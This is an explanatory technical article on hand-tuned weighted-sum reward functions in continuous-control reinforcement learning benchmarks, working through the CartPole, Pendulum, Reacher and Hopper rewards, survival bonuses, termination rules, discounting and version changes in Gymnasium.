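# Hand-tuned weighted-sum reward functions in continuous-control benchmarks: design, brittleness and alternatives

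## What a reward function is and why benchmarks add up weighted terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each decision the program receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. The reward function is the formula that produces this number, and somebody has to write it. In the standard tasks for continuous control, where the program sets forces and torques that can take any value in a range, the formula is usually a weighted sum. The designer picks several measurable quantities, such as distance from a target, speed or motor torque, multiplies each by a hand-chosen weight, and adds the results.

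### One task, step by step

Cart-pole balancing is among the oldest of these tasks. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the program pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) includes it in a set of 31 tasks. This version is a simple example that uses all the basic reward terms.

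The *state* is the situation at one moment: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity. The *action* a is the horizontal force on the cart. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the learner picks an action in each state. After each step the learner receives the reward

r = 10 − (1 − cos θ) − 0.00001 · a²

and the process repeats until the *episode*, one complete attempt, comes to an end. Here that happens when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, when the pole leans by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), or after 500 steps.

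The learner maximises the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.99, the value Duan and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Within the permitted range of angles, 1 − cos θ never exceeds 0.02, so the angle term subtracts at most 0.02 from a reward of 10. A force of 10 units subtracts another 0.001. The total reward is therefore about ten points for each step before the pole falls, almost regardless of how upright the pole is during those steps. A random policy scored 77 in the benchmark, or roughly eight steps.

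### Two ways for an episode to end

If the pole falls, the episode ends because of what the learner did, which is called *termination*. If the pole is still up after 500 steps, the episode ends only because time ran out, which is called *truncation*. OpenAI Gym, the software library that made many of these tasks standard, reported both with a single "done" signal. Its successor reports them separately, and *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) explains why with the example of a car race. If crossing the line after the last lap counts as termination, the learner loses nothing by finishing at a speed certain to put the car into the wall a second later. If it counts as truncation, the learner should drive as though the race continued.

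The distinction between termination and truncation also matters inside the algorithm, because many algorithms estimate each state's value, meaning the return to expect from there onwards. A well-balanced cart-pole earns about 10 per step, and earning 10 per step forever at γ = 0.99 is worth 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000. If the program mistakes the cutoff at step 500 for a fall, it records a value of 10 for a state that it would otherwise rate at 1,000, although nothing about the cart or the pole has changed. The remedy is to count nothing after a termination and to add the estimated future value after a truncation.

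*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed how much this choice can change behaviour. Its test robot was Hopper, a simulated single leg that earns reward for moving forward. When the learner could see how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward at the end. When the algorithm instead treated the time limit as an interruption, training episodes of only 200 steps produced a hopper that kept going for at least a million steps. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the separate treatment of time limits as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

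### Why designers add terms together

The cart-pole reward is one instance of a general form:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a measured quantity, and each w is its weight, which is negative for quantities the designer wants less of. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) describes such linear combinations, often of squared quantities, as the commonly adopted kind of reward function.

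Benchmarks add up weighted terms partly because the obvious alternative, a reward only on success, can be very hard to learn from. A learner that never succeeds by accident receives only zeros, which don't indicate how to improve. Duan and colleagues gave simulated robots a reward of 1 for reaching the goal of a maze and 0 otherwise, and every algorithm that completed the runs scored exactly 0.0. The robots had to learn to move as well as to navigate, though, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) offers a cleaner comparison. It classes swinging the cart-pole's pole up from below as easy, with a budget of one million steps, if the reward is graded, but as medium, with three million, if only success is rewarded. Balancing a pole that starts upright is classed as easy under either reward, presumably because even a clumsy policy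 collects some reward at the start. So success-only rewards hinder learning most when the learner starts far from success.

Control engineering supplied a ready-made template. Engineers had long designed controllers by minimising a quadratic cost: squared deviations from the target plus squared control effort, each with a weight. For linear systems this problem has an exact solution, which made the squares attractive in the first place. Reinforcement learning took over the form with the sign reversed. The swing-up task in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) uses

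r = −θ² − 0.1θ̇² − 0.05x² − 0.1ẋ²

where x is the cart's position and the dots mark velocities. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) makes the inheritance explicit and treats reward functions as surrogates for the traditional quadratic costs.

Benchmarks also add up terms because nearly all the algorithms maximise a single expected sum of rewards. A designer who cares about speed, balance and energy therefore has to turn three measurements into one number, and addition is the simplest way to do it.

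The Walker-Run task in the DeepMind Control Suite, another widely used benchmark, multiplies terms instead of only adding them. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) gives its reward as ((3 · stand + upright) / 4) · (5 · move + 1) / 6, where each named quantity is itself a reward for one aspect of the motion. A robot that scores zero for both height (stand) and uprightness earns nothing, however fast it slides along the floor, whereas a plain sum would still reward its speed.

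### Exchange rates

That sliding robot illustrates what a weighted sum does: it sets a price at which one quantity buys another. Swimmer, a three-link robot in the benchmark by Duan and colleagues, has a reward with just two terms,

r = v − 0.005 · ‖a‖²

where v is forward speed and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared actions, here the torques at the joints. One extra unit of speed is worth 200 units of squared torque, because 200 × 0.005 = 1. This is the *exchange rate* between the terms. For Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner in the same benchmark and with the same stated goal of moving forward as quickly as possible, the torque weight is 0.05, so a unit of speed buys only 20 units of squared torque.

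To see the consequences in a toy model, suppose a robot has one motor and its speed in metres per second is 0.1a, where a is the torque. Setting the derivative of the reward to zero gives the best torque under each formula.

| Reward | Best torque | Resulting speed |
|---|---|---|
| v − 0.005a² | 10 | 1 m/s |
| 10v − 0.05a² (both weights × 10) | 10 | 1 m/s |
| v − 0.05a² (torque weight × 10) | 1 | 0.1 m/s |
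| v − 0.005a², with v in cm/s | 1,000 | 100 m/s |

Multiplying every weight by the same positive constant does not change the best policy. This holds well beyond the toy model, because if every reward is c times larger, so is every return, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Changing a single weight does move the optimum, and so does changing a unit without adjusting the weights. Switching from metres to centimetres, for example, multiplies the speed term by 100. A real motor would reach its limit long before a torque of 1,000, so the learner would run it at its maximum torque.

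The invariance applies to the best policy, but less to whether an algorithm will find it. Duan and colleagues found the algorithm DDPG more sensitive to reward scale than its competitors, and they multiplied all its rewards by 0.1, which seemed to make training more stable.

Some designers handle units and priorities separately. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescales eight kinds of error and then takes a weighted average, with a high weight on roll angle for a barrel roll. Rescaling removes the arbitrary effect of units, but the designer must still choose how much each error counts relative to the others, and the choice of scaling range partly determines this too.

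How much a wrong weight matters depends on whether the terms conflict. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained simulated human arms on pointing tasks. With no penalty for effort, varying the distance term's weight over three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference, and any success bonus between 0.5 and 100 gave perfect accuracy on one task. The distance term and the bonus both favour reaching the target, so their relative weights hardly matter. Once an effort penalty was added, its weight relative to the distance term became important.

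A weight can also change how long training takes and still produce a good policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026), penalty weights between 0.03 and 0.2 on the use of the steering flaps all produced good policies with low control effort. But with a weight of 0.2, the policy needed about a million training steps to follow the whole trajectory, when 250,000 to 600,000 were usually enough. With a weight of 0.5, it needed 2.2 million. These figures are rough because each setting was trained only once.

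A designer may not want a policy to give up one objective to gain on another. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) uses a smoothed minimum instead of a plain weighted sum for its main control targets. The smoothed minimum mainly rewards improving whichever objective is currently worst.

### Adding a constant

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change how policies rank. Adding a constant b to every reward also preserves the ranking if every episode lasts exactly N steps, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return (bN without discounting). If the policy can influence when the episode ends, the ranking can change, because a positive b rewards staying alive and a negative b penalizes it.

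Subtracting 11 from the cart-pole reward at every step changes its leading 10 to −1. Balancing for all 500 steps then gives an undiscounted return of −500 or lower, while letting the pole drop after eight steps gives a return slightly below −8. The best policy is to drop the pole as fast as possible, because termination is equivalent to receiving zero reward at every later step. Multiplying the reward by a constant leaves that zero unchanged, but adding a constant shifts the value of every step before termination relative to it.

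Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested this on a simulated two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. With no bonus, the walker struggled to discover a basic gait and tended to fall forward. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance but never took a step. The default of 1 did clearly best. These results show where one learning algorithm got stuck, and the optimal behavior under each bonus might look different from what the walker learned, but its behavior changed with the bonus in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

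### Where the benchmarks come from

Duan and colleagues released their tasks in 2016 because the field had no commonly adopted benchmark for continuous control. They simulated simple dynamics with Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine, and walking and running with MuJoCo, a three-dimensional engine that models contacts better. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes Gym as a collection of tasks with a common interface, a few of them adapted from Duan and colleagues' benchmark. Gymnasium is the maintained successor to Gym. Its Pendulum task belongs to the "classic control" family, LunarLander runs on Box2D, and Hopper and Reacher run on MuJoCo.

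The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, says the MuJoCo robot models date from around 2012 and are unrealistic compared with actual robots. It also says that hundreds, if not thousands, of papers use them. Most researchers therefore find these reward functions already written. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) notes that many have never had to write one, although in a real application the choice of reward function can decide whether a project succeeds.

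### Three jobs for one formula

A benchmark's reward function has to state the goal, make the goal learnable and score algorithms for comparison. These jobs call for different formulas.

A penalty on torque may be part of the goal, if the designer wants economical movement, and still hinder learning. Duan and colleagues noted that learning can get stuck early when effort and falling are penalized, because a robot that cannot yet walk does best by staying where it is or slowly diving forward. For new robot models, the Farama Foundation recommends starting with a control-cost weight of zero and raising it as needed, which is tuning by trial and error. By contrast, shaping terms, which exist only to guide learning, help the learner but can distort the goal unless they take a special form called potential-based shaping.

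Benchmarks also use the reward to score algorithms. Brockman and colleagues defined an algorithm's final performance as its average reward per episode after learning, so every shaping term and survival bonus counts towards the published result. They also promised a new version number for any change to a task, because results from before and after would not be comparable. This makes a weight hard to correct once papers have reported scores under it. In their walker experiment, Reda and colleagues trained with the survival bonus but scored every policy without it.

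## Pendulum and Reacher: accuracy against speed and effort

Pendulum and Reacher are two of the smallest tasks in Gymnasium. In Pendulum, a weak motor must swing a rigid rod upright from wherever it starts and hold it there. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a randomly placed target. Both rewards consist entirely of penalties, and episodes in both tasks last a fixed number of steps, so a learner cannot avoid further penalties by ending an episode early.

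### Pendulum's three terms

The Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* documentation gives the reward for each step as

r = −(θ² + 0.1 · θ̇² + 0.001 · τ²)

where θ is the rod's angle from upright in radians, θ̇ is its angular velocity and τ is the motor's torque. The simulator limits all three quantities, which fixes the largest penalty that each term can produce.

| Term | Limit | Largest penalty per step |
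|---|---|---|
| θ² | π radians (hanging straight down) | 9.87 |
| 0.1 · θ̇² | 8 radians per second | 6.4 |
| 0.001 · τ² | 2 newton metres | 0.004 |

The worst possible reward is therefore −16.27. The best is zero, for a rod that stands upright and motionless with the motor off.

Full torque lowers the reward by 0.004 per step, as much as a tilt of √0.004 ≈ 0.063 radians, or 3.6 degrees. Unless the rod is nearly upright, running the motor at full torque hardly changes the reward. Even near upright, the effort term is weak. Starting from rest, one step of full torque gives the rod a speed of 0.3 radians per second, which lowers the reward by 0.009, more than twice the penalty for the torque. The speed term therefore provides most of the penalty for flicking the motor back and forth.

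The formula measures the angle the short way round. *Which Model to Trust* (2021), a comparison of learning algorithms that build a model of their environment, writes this wrapping into the formula explicitly and otherwise uses the same three weights. Without the wrapping, a rod that had gone once around and come to rest upright would have an angle of 2π and lose 39.5 points per step despite this perfect result.

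### The swing-up

The motor cannot simply lift the rod. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.custom.pendulum*, a copy of the task in a widely used machine-learning library, the rod's angular acceleration is

θ̈ = 15 sin θ + 3τ

Gravity contributes up to 15 to the rod's angular acceleration and the motor at most 6. The motor can hold the rod still only where 15 sin θ is no more than 6, within about 24 degrees of upright or of hanging straight down. To get through the region in between, the policy has to build up speed by swinging the rod back and forth.

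By conservation of energy, the rod can coast from the bottom to the top only if it passes the bottom with θ̇²/2 = 30, so its speed must be √60 ≈ 7.7 radians per second, just under the simulator's limit of 8. The penalty at the bottom is then 9.87 + 0.1 × 60 ≈ 15.9 per step, against 9.87 for hanging still. If the motor applies full torque all the way up, about 5.0 radians per second is enough, and the penalty at the bottom is about 12.3. In both cases, the rod needs this speed to reach the top, but the policy scores worse at that moment than one that does nothing.

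The motor can also push steadily in one direction and hold the rod 24 degrees away from hanging. This gives a penalty of about 7.5 per step, which is better than hanging still. A learner that has found this position has to let the rod fall back through the bottom before it can do any better.

The code computes each step's cost from the angle and speed before the motor acts, so the torque chosen at a step affects that step's reward only through the 0.001τ² penalty. A learner that maximized only the immediate reward would therefore always choose zero torque. A push's effect on angle and speed changes only later rewards, which the return adds up.

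Over an episode of 200 steps, or ten seconds, the difference is large. The figures below come from simulations in which the rod starts at rest at the bottom. In the swing-up, the motor pushes in the direction of motion until the rod has enough energy to coast to the top.

| Behaviour | Approximate return |
|---|---|
| Hang still | −1,970 |
| Lean at 24 degrees from hanging | −1,490 |
| Swing up, then balance | −370 |

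The swing-up takes about 60 steps. Seven of them incur a noticeably larger penalty than hanging still, all as the rod swings quickly past the bottom. The penalty is smaller in the other steps because the rod spends much of its time well above the hanging position, and it is almost zero during the 140 steps of balancing that follow.

Even a policy that incurred the worst possible penalty, 16.27, on every step of the swing-up would score higher than hanging still if it got the rod upright within 121 steps. Discounting with γ = 0.99 lowers this limit to 74 steps, because the good rewards come last.

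Of the 370 points that the swing-up loses, the angle accounts for about 290, speed for about 80 and torque for about 0.2. The speed weight could grow about 20-fold, or the torque weight more than 8,000-fold, before this particular manoeuvre did no better than hanging still. Setting the torque weight to 0.01 or 0.0001 instead of 0.001 would therefore leave the swing-up problem practically unchanged, although a much larger weight would favour gentler pushes.

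### Reacher and its uncertain weight

Reacher's reward has only two terms:

r = −d − w · ‖a‖²

Here d is the distance in metres from fingertip to target, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared actions. Each joint has one action, between −1 and 1. An episode lasts 50 steps of 0.02 seconds, so the arm has one second to reach the target and stay there.

The documentation is inconsistent about w. The Farama Foundation's *Reacher* page for version 5 of the task gives a default of 0.1, while the version 4 page applies no coefficient to the control term, which amounts to w = 1. Yet the version 5 notes describe the new defaults as effectively the same as in version 4.

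Probably w is 1 in both versions, and the 0.1 came from the documentation of Pusher, a related task in which an arm pushes an object to a goal. The Farama Foundation gives Pusher's control term a weight of 0.1 in version 4 and the same default in version 5. The Reacher page also calls the arm "the walker" and gives 5 × 0.01 as 0.02, which suggests copying and haste. *Which Model to Trust* also lists Reacher with w = 1, though for a version built on a different physics engine, PyBullet.

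The two values set very different trade-offs between distance and torque. The table shows how far the fingertip must be from the target for the distance penalty in one step to equal the torque penalty.

| Action | Equivalent distance, w = 0.1 | Equivalent distance, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on one joint | 1 mm | 1 cm |
| 0.3 on one joint | 9 mm | 9 cm |
| 1 on one joint (full torque) | 10 cm | 1 m |
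| 1 on both joints | 20 cm | 2 m |

The arm is about 21 cm long and the target always lies within 20 cm of its base, so the fingertip is never much more than 40 cm from the target. With w = 1, a single step of full torque on one joint therefore incurs a larger penalty than the worst possible position.

Moving is still better than staying put, because effort is penalized once, while the distance it saves counts at every later step. With w = 1, a full-torque step raises the total reward if it leaves the fingertip more than 2.5 cm closer to the target for the remaining 40 steps. With w = 0.1, it needs to gain only 2.5 mm. Because the penalty squares the torque, a policy can also reduce it greatly by spreading its effort out. Ten steps at a torque of 0.1 incur a tenth of the total penalty of one step at full torque. And since the arm moves in a horizontal plane, it needs no torque to stay on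 the target once it has stopped there. A tenfold difference in w should therefore mostly affect how fast the arm moves, and much less where it ends up.

But the choice of weight makes a large difference to the score of a bad policy. If the actions are random and uniform between −1 and 1, ‖a‖² averages 2/3, so the effort penalty over 50 steps averages about 33 points with w = 1 and 3.3 with w = 0.1. Running random actions is therefore a quick way to check which weight an installed copy uses. Version 5 also lets researchers set the weight, which is safer than relying on the default.

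### Squared distance and plain distance

Pendulum penalizes the square of its angle error, while Reacher penalizes plain distance to the target. The difference matters most close to the target, where a squared penalty flattens out. In Pendulum, moving the rod from 180 degrees to 179 gains 359 times as much reward as moving it from 1 degree to 0. In Reacher, each centimetre closer to the target, including the last, gains the same reward.

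*STARC* (2023), a framework for measuring how much two reward functions differ, includes a test reward that takes Reacher's original reward and subtracts 0.2 times the distance to a second, randomly placed point at least 0.5 units from the target. The best place for the fingertip to rest is still on the target, because moving towards the second point loses 1 unit of reward for every 0.2 it gains. If both distances were squared, the best resting place would move a sixth of the way towards the second point, or about 8 cm if the two are half a metre apart. The squared penalty is so flat near the target that even a weak competing term can shift the optimum.

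Pendulum avoids this problem because its terms don't compete at the goal. An upright, motionless rod needs no torque, so all three penalties reach zero together and the best policy is perfectly accurate. But the learner gets very little information about small remaining errors. A rod that stands 1 degree off for 140 steps loses about 0.04 points, in an episode where the swing-up alone may lose 370 points. A Reacher fingertip that stops 1 cm short for 40 steps loses 0.4 points, about a tenth of a good policy's total score of around −4.

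The slope of a plain distance penalty doesn't shrink with the error, so it reverses abruptly as the fingertip crosses the target. A squared penalty produces progressively smaller corrections near the goal, which makes gradient-based learning smoother and strains motors less.

Squaring the distance also makes the effort penalty relatively larger if its weight w stays the same. Reacher's distances are all below one metre, so squaring makes them smaller. With w = 0.1, full torque on one joint would carry the same penalty as being 32 cm from the target, compared with 10 cm under plain distance.

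Even with plain distance, the published score says little about final precision. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) reports an average return of −3.9 on Reacher version 5 for its own algorithm and −11.1 for PPO, a popular standard method, after a million training steps. Leaving torque aside, an arm could score −3.9 by averaging 20 cm from the target for 10 steps and then stopping almost 5 cm short. It could also score −3.9 by taking 19 steps over the approach and then staying within about 3 mm. The return adds up speed of arrival and accuracy after arrival, and nobody can separate them again from the total. (PPO's average is also very uncertain, at plus or minus 8.5 over ten training runs, so a few runs probably failed badly and pulled it down.)

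### What version 5 corrected

Version 5 of Reacher came out with Gymnasium 1.0.0 on 8 October 2024, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*. One of its corrections was to measure the fingertip's distance from the target after the simulator moves the arm. Earlier versions measured it before the move, so each action earned a reward based on the fingertip's previous position.

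If d₀ is the distance at the start and d₅₀ the distance after the last step, the old version added up d₀ to d₄₉, and version 5 adds up d₁ to d₅₀. The same movement therefore scores d₀ − d₅₀ higher in version 5. For an arm that starts 20 cm away and ends on the target, the difference is 0.2 points. The score of −3.9 above has a reported uncertainty of only 0.1, so the shift is large enough to make one algorithm look better than another when two papers used different versions. The *Mujoco (gym)* documentation for EnvPool, a library that reimplements these tasks, lists the same reward threshold of −3.75 for both versions, so the threshold is slightly easier to reach in version 5.

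The correction should have much less influence on what a learner does. Each distance now enters the return one step earlier, which with γ = 0.99 makes it count about 1% more relative to effort. The last action of the episode now also affects the distance term, whereas before it affected only the torque penalty. Pendulum still has the old timing, at least in the PyTorch copy, so the torque on its final step cannot improve the return.

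A second correction affected only the log, which reports the individual reward terms alongside the total. The version 5 notes list a fix for a control term that had not been multiplied by its weight. This is the best argument that Reacher's weight was really 0.1, since a weight of 1 would have left nothing to fix. But the entry may also have come from Pusher. Pusher's version 4 reward multiplied the control term by 0.1 after computing it, so a log without the weight would have overstated the effort penalty by a factor of ten. Such an error does not affect training or total scores, but it misleads anyone who uses the log to work out whether a policy lost points to distance or to effort, as designers do when adjusting weights.

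Version 5 also dropped the vertical distance between fingertip and target, which was always zero, from the observation. The observation now has 10 numbers instead of 11, so a policy trained on version 4 won't run on version 5 unless someone adds the zero back. To compare old and new results fairly, researchers can add the zero and rescore the old policy on version 5, or retrain both algorithms on the same version. Subtracting a fixed correction from the old averages won't work, because the difference in score between versions depends on where each episode started and ended.

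Tasks with the same name can have different rewards. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced its own versions of Pendulum and Reacher with a standardised structure, so scores from the suite aren't comparable with scores from Gymnasium.

### Reasons for the weights, and experiments that change them

The documentation for the two tasks lists the weights but gives no reason for them, and no comment in the PyTorch code explains them. Pendulum's weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.001 are all powers of ten, which suggests that somebody chose an order of magnitude for each and stopped when the task worked. This is a guess, but the swing-up arithmetic shows that finer tuning of the torque weight would have made little difference.

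Experiments on these weights are also scarce. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) comes closest, with a larger Reacher that has seven joints, a squared distance and an adjustable effort weight ρ. At each value of ρ tested, its three exploration methods performed equally well. But the experiment was designed to compare algorithms, so it doesn't establish how ρ affected the arm's accuracy. Actions in this Reacher also range from −20 to 20, compared with −1 to 1 in Gymnasium's, so the penalty for full torque on one joint is 400ρ. Even a weight of 0.001 would penalize that torque as much as being 63 cm from the goal.

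*Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (2022) dropped Reacher's effort term and kept only the distance term, because its method learns a reward from human judgements and people watching the arm can't see how much torque it uses. Other researchers have kept the objectives but stopped adding them together, either by rewriting these rewards in graded logic or by specifying Pendulum's goal in temporal logic.

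## Hopper: forward speed, a survival bonus and a rule for ending the episode

Hopper is a simulated two-dimensional leg that has to hop forward. It has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, and the policy sets the torque at the three joints between them. Episodes in Pendulum and Reacher always last the same number of steps, but a Hopper episode ends early if the robot falls. The best-scoring behaviour therefore depends on the ending rule as well as the reward formula.

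### Time upright and distance travelled

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation gives the reward for each step as

r = 1 + v − 0.001 · ‖a‖²

Here v is the torso's forward speed in metres per second, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the three squared actions, each between −1 and 1. The 1 is a *survival bonus*, which the robot earns only while it is "healthy". Its torso must be more than 0.7 metres up and lean less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) either way. All other state variables must stay strictly between −100 and 100, presumably to catch simulations that have gone wrong. The robot starts upright at 1.25 metres. The episode terminates as soon as the robot breaks any of these limits, and otherwise runs for 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds, or eight seconds.

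Full torque on all three joints makes ‖a‖² equal to 3, which lowers the reward by 0.003 per step and by 3 points over a whole episode. Moving 3 millimetres per second faster makes up for it. Effort is practically free, so the return depends almost entirely on time and distance. Each metre forward adds 1 / 0.008 = 125 points, however quickly the robot covers it:

return ≈ steps survived + 125 × metres travelled

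Staying upright for the whole episode is therefore worth as much as travelling eight metres.

The documentation also lists a reward threshold of 3,800, the score at which the task counts as solved. A hopper that survives all 1,000 steps needs another 2,800 points from distance, which means travelling 22.4 metres at an average of 2.8 metres per second, including the start from rest.

| Behaviour | Steps survived | Distance | Return |
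|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still throughout | 1,000 | 0 m | 1,000 |
| Hop at 1 m/s, fall after 4 seconds | 500 | 4 m | 1,000 |
| Hop at 3 m/s, fall after 2 seconds | 250 | 6 m | 1,000 |
| Hop at 2.8 m/s throughout | 1,000 | 22.4 m | 3,800 |

*Accelerate Reinforcement Learning with PID Controllers in the Pendulum Simulations* (2022) contains a real example of the case in the first row. Its trained Hopper policy, which seemed to have learned to do nothing until time ran out, scored higher on average (989 points) than a conventional feedback controller (581).

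### What a fall costs

The formula has no penalty for falling, but a robot that falls loses the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode. The size of that loss depends on the policy and on the survival bonus.

Without the bonus, a hopper that stands still earns nothing and loses nothing by falling. If it falls forward without bending, its torso moves about 0.25 metres before the tilt limit ends the episode. That movement earns about 31 points, so falling forward scores higher than standing. With the bonus, standing earns 1,000 points, while falling forward earns about 31 plus one for each step the fall lasts. The walker that Reda and colleagues trained with different bonuses showed the same pattern.

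*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examined the same interaction by plotting how total cost varies with the movements chosen when balancing a pendulum upright. Early termination created additional local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves, unless there was a survival bonus, in which case it removed local optima. The paper argues that earlier work had underemphasised the danger of combining termination with negative rewards. Hopper's default reward largely avoids this danger, because it turns negative only when the robot moves backwards at about 1 metre per second or faster.

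### The discount factor changes the comparison

Benchmark scores normally leave out the discounting that most algorithms use in training. With γ = 0.99, standing still for ever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. A hopper moving at 3 metres per second earns about 4 per step, so n steps before a fall are worth

4 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) / (1 − 0.99)

This passes 100 at n = 29, after less than a quarter of a second. In the undiscounted comparison, the hopper needed 250 steps to match the reward for eight seconds of standing.

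| Discount factor | Value of standing for ever | Steps at 3 m/s that match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 29 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 288 |

These sprints are idealised, because a real hopper starts from rest. If it accelerates at a constant 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 80 steps for its return to match that of standing still at γ = 0.99.

Neither behaviour is the best available, since hopping at 3 metres per second without ever falling is worth 400 at γ = 0.99. The discount factor can also change which of two competent policies scores higher if the faster one is riskier. Suppose one policy hops at 2 metres per second and never falls, and another hops at 3 metres per second with a 1-in-300 chance of falling at each step. At γ = 0.99 the safe policy is worth 300 and the risky one about 301, so the objective does not favour the safe one. Yet over 1,000 undiscounted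 steps the safe policy scores 3,000 and the risky one averages about 1,160.

Two researchers who use the same reward formula with different discount factors have set their learners different tasks. Gymnasium leaves the discount factor to the researcher. MushroomRL, another reinforcement-learning library, makes γ = 0.99 a setting of the task itself, alongside the reward weights and the health limits (*Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*). *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) replaced the discounted sum with other ways of combining Hopper's step rewards. The robot's behaviour differed distinctly between them, although the reward for each step stayed the same.

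The health limits are also part of the task. The 0.2-radian limit rules out running with a pronounced forward lean, although the formula has no term for posture. For other robots, the Farama Foundation recommends setting the height limits to fit the body. Its example for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, allows heights between 0.48 and 0.68 metres, so a high jump would end the episode just as a fall would.

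An older page of Gym documentation reverses these limits, saying that the episode ends when the hopper rises above 0.7 metres or leans by less than 0.2 radians. That rule would end every episode at the starting position.

### The version 5 fix and the control weight

Before version 5, the robot received the survival bonus on every step, including the one on which it became unhealthy. Version 5 removed the bonus from that step. Under the default settings the episode ends there, so the change lowers the score by one point if the robot falls and has no effect if the episode lasts the full 1,000 steps. Old and new scores therefore remain comparable with respect to this change.

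The Farama Foundation reports that the correction makes learning faster. One point is tiny next to a return of 3,800, but it is a larger share of the total early in training, when a hopper may fall within a few dozen steps. That may be why the correction helps.

The maintainers' advice to raise the control weight from zero is meant for new robots. Their examples use 0.001 for ANYmal, 0.05 for the smaller four-legged Go1, and zero for a prototype with the humanoid OP3. Hopper's default weight of 0.001 is so small that setting it to zero would change the return by at most 3 points.

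*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) gives Hopper's control weight as 0.1, a hundred times the default. Full torque on all joints then subtracts 0.3 from the reward at each step, or up to 300 points an episode, and makes up for this only if the robot moves at least 0.3 metres per second faster as a result. Scores under this reward aren't comparable with standard Hopper scores, especially for policies that use a lot of torque.

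Experiments that vary only the control weight are hard to find. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) comes close with a method that adjusts penalty weights automatically during training. Its hopper reward kept the speed term and the survival bonus but penalised absolute torque and body tilt. The stricter penalties delayed progress on speed, because the learner spent the first 50,000 steps mainly reducing them. The hopper then moved forward and improved steadily while keeping torque and tilt low. Because the penalty terms changed along with their weights, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a larger control weight.

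### Training without the bonus

Other researchers have also changed the survival bonus, with conflicting results. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) trained policies by randomly changing their parameters and comparing the returns. The paper argues that the bonus discourages a learner from exploring policies that fall early, which it needs to do to discover locomotion. The method therefore subtracted the bonus during training, and it learned all six of the popular MuJoCo locomotion tasks.

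*Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022), which also searches over whole policies, reports the same problem on Humanoid, a simulated human figure that earns a bonus of 5 per step. The bonus encouraged policies that stood still until the episode ended, which earns 5,000 points. The remedy was again to subtract the bonus during training.

Reda and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for their walker. They used TD3, which adjusts a policy gradually based on estimated future rewards, and without the bonus it got stuck on falling forward. A random search compares whole policies, and even without the bonus, a policy that hops twice before falling outscores one that hops once. This may let random search keep improving where TD3 got stuck. But the robots and simulators also differed, so the algorithm may not fully explain the different results.

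The action format also affects how likely the policy is to stand still and collect the survival bonus. In some experiments, Reda and colleagues had the policy choose target joint angles, which a low-level controller turned into torques. Constant target angles are enough to hold a standing pose, so the policy could collect the bonus easily and was more likely to get stuck standing. They addressed this by first training from a wider range of starting poses.

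*Deep Exploration with PAC-Bayes* (2024) removed the bonus to create tasks with sparse rewards, because a bonus for staying healthy gives the learner a signal of intermediate success. Two of its Hopper variants set the bonus to zero, and the harder one also gives no forward reward until the robot has moved some distance.

### Training without early termination

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) trained Hopper, Walker and Humanoid with and without early termination, and removed the survival bonus in both cases. TD3 and a modified version of it learned to move when a fall ended the episode, but not when the episode continued after a fall.

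*DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, offers an explanation of why early termination helps. Without it, most of the early training data shows a character struggling on the ground, and the neural network uses much of its capacity to model those useless states. Termination also works as a shaping term that discourages falling.

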